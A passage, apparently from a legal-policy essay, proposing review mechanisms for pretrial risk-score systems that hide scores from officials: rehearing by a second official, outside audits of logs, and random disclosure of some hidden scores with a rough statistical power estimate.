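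An agency would need someone in a similar position, independent of both the official and the company that supplies the scores. Pretrial decisions often take minutes, so a full argument beforehand would rarely be practical. Both sides could receive the hidden score right after the decision, and either could ask for a second official, who sees everything, to decide the case again. If the agency hid 6,000 scores a year and people challenged 5% of them, it would have to repeat 300 decisions, which would take 100 hours at 20 minutes each.

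A fresh decision would also avoid the problem in *Luce*. The second official would only have to decide whether to release the defendant, not work out what the first official would have done with the score or whether hiding it was harmless.

Individual challenges won't reveal every fault, because each lawyer sees only a few cases. A policy might hide low scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones without any single case looking strange. An outside auditor with access to all the logs could detect such a pattern, or detect that a company was hiding the scores officials were likely to reject.

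The auditor would learn more if the system showed a random 5% of the scores it would otherwise hide. Comparing those cases with the rest would show how much hiding scores changes officials' decisions. With 300 scores shown and 5,700 hidden, and about half of defendants released, the auditor would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an 8-percentage-point difference in release rates. Smaller effects could easily go unnoticed for a year, even though a 4-point difference across the 5,700 hidden scores would change the outcome for about 228 people.
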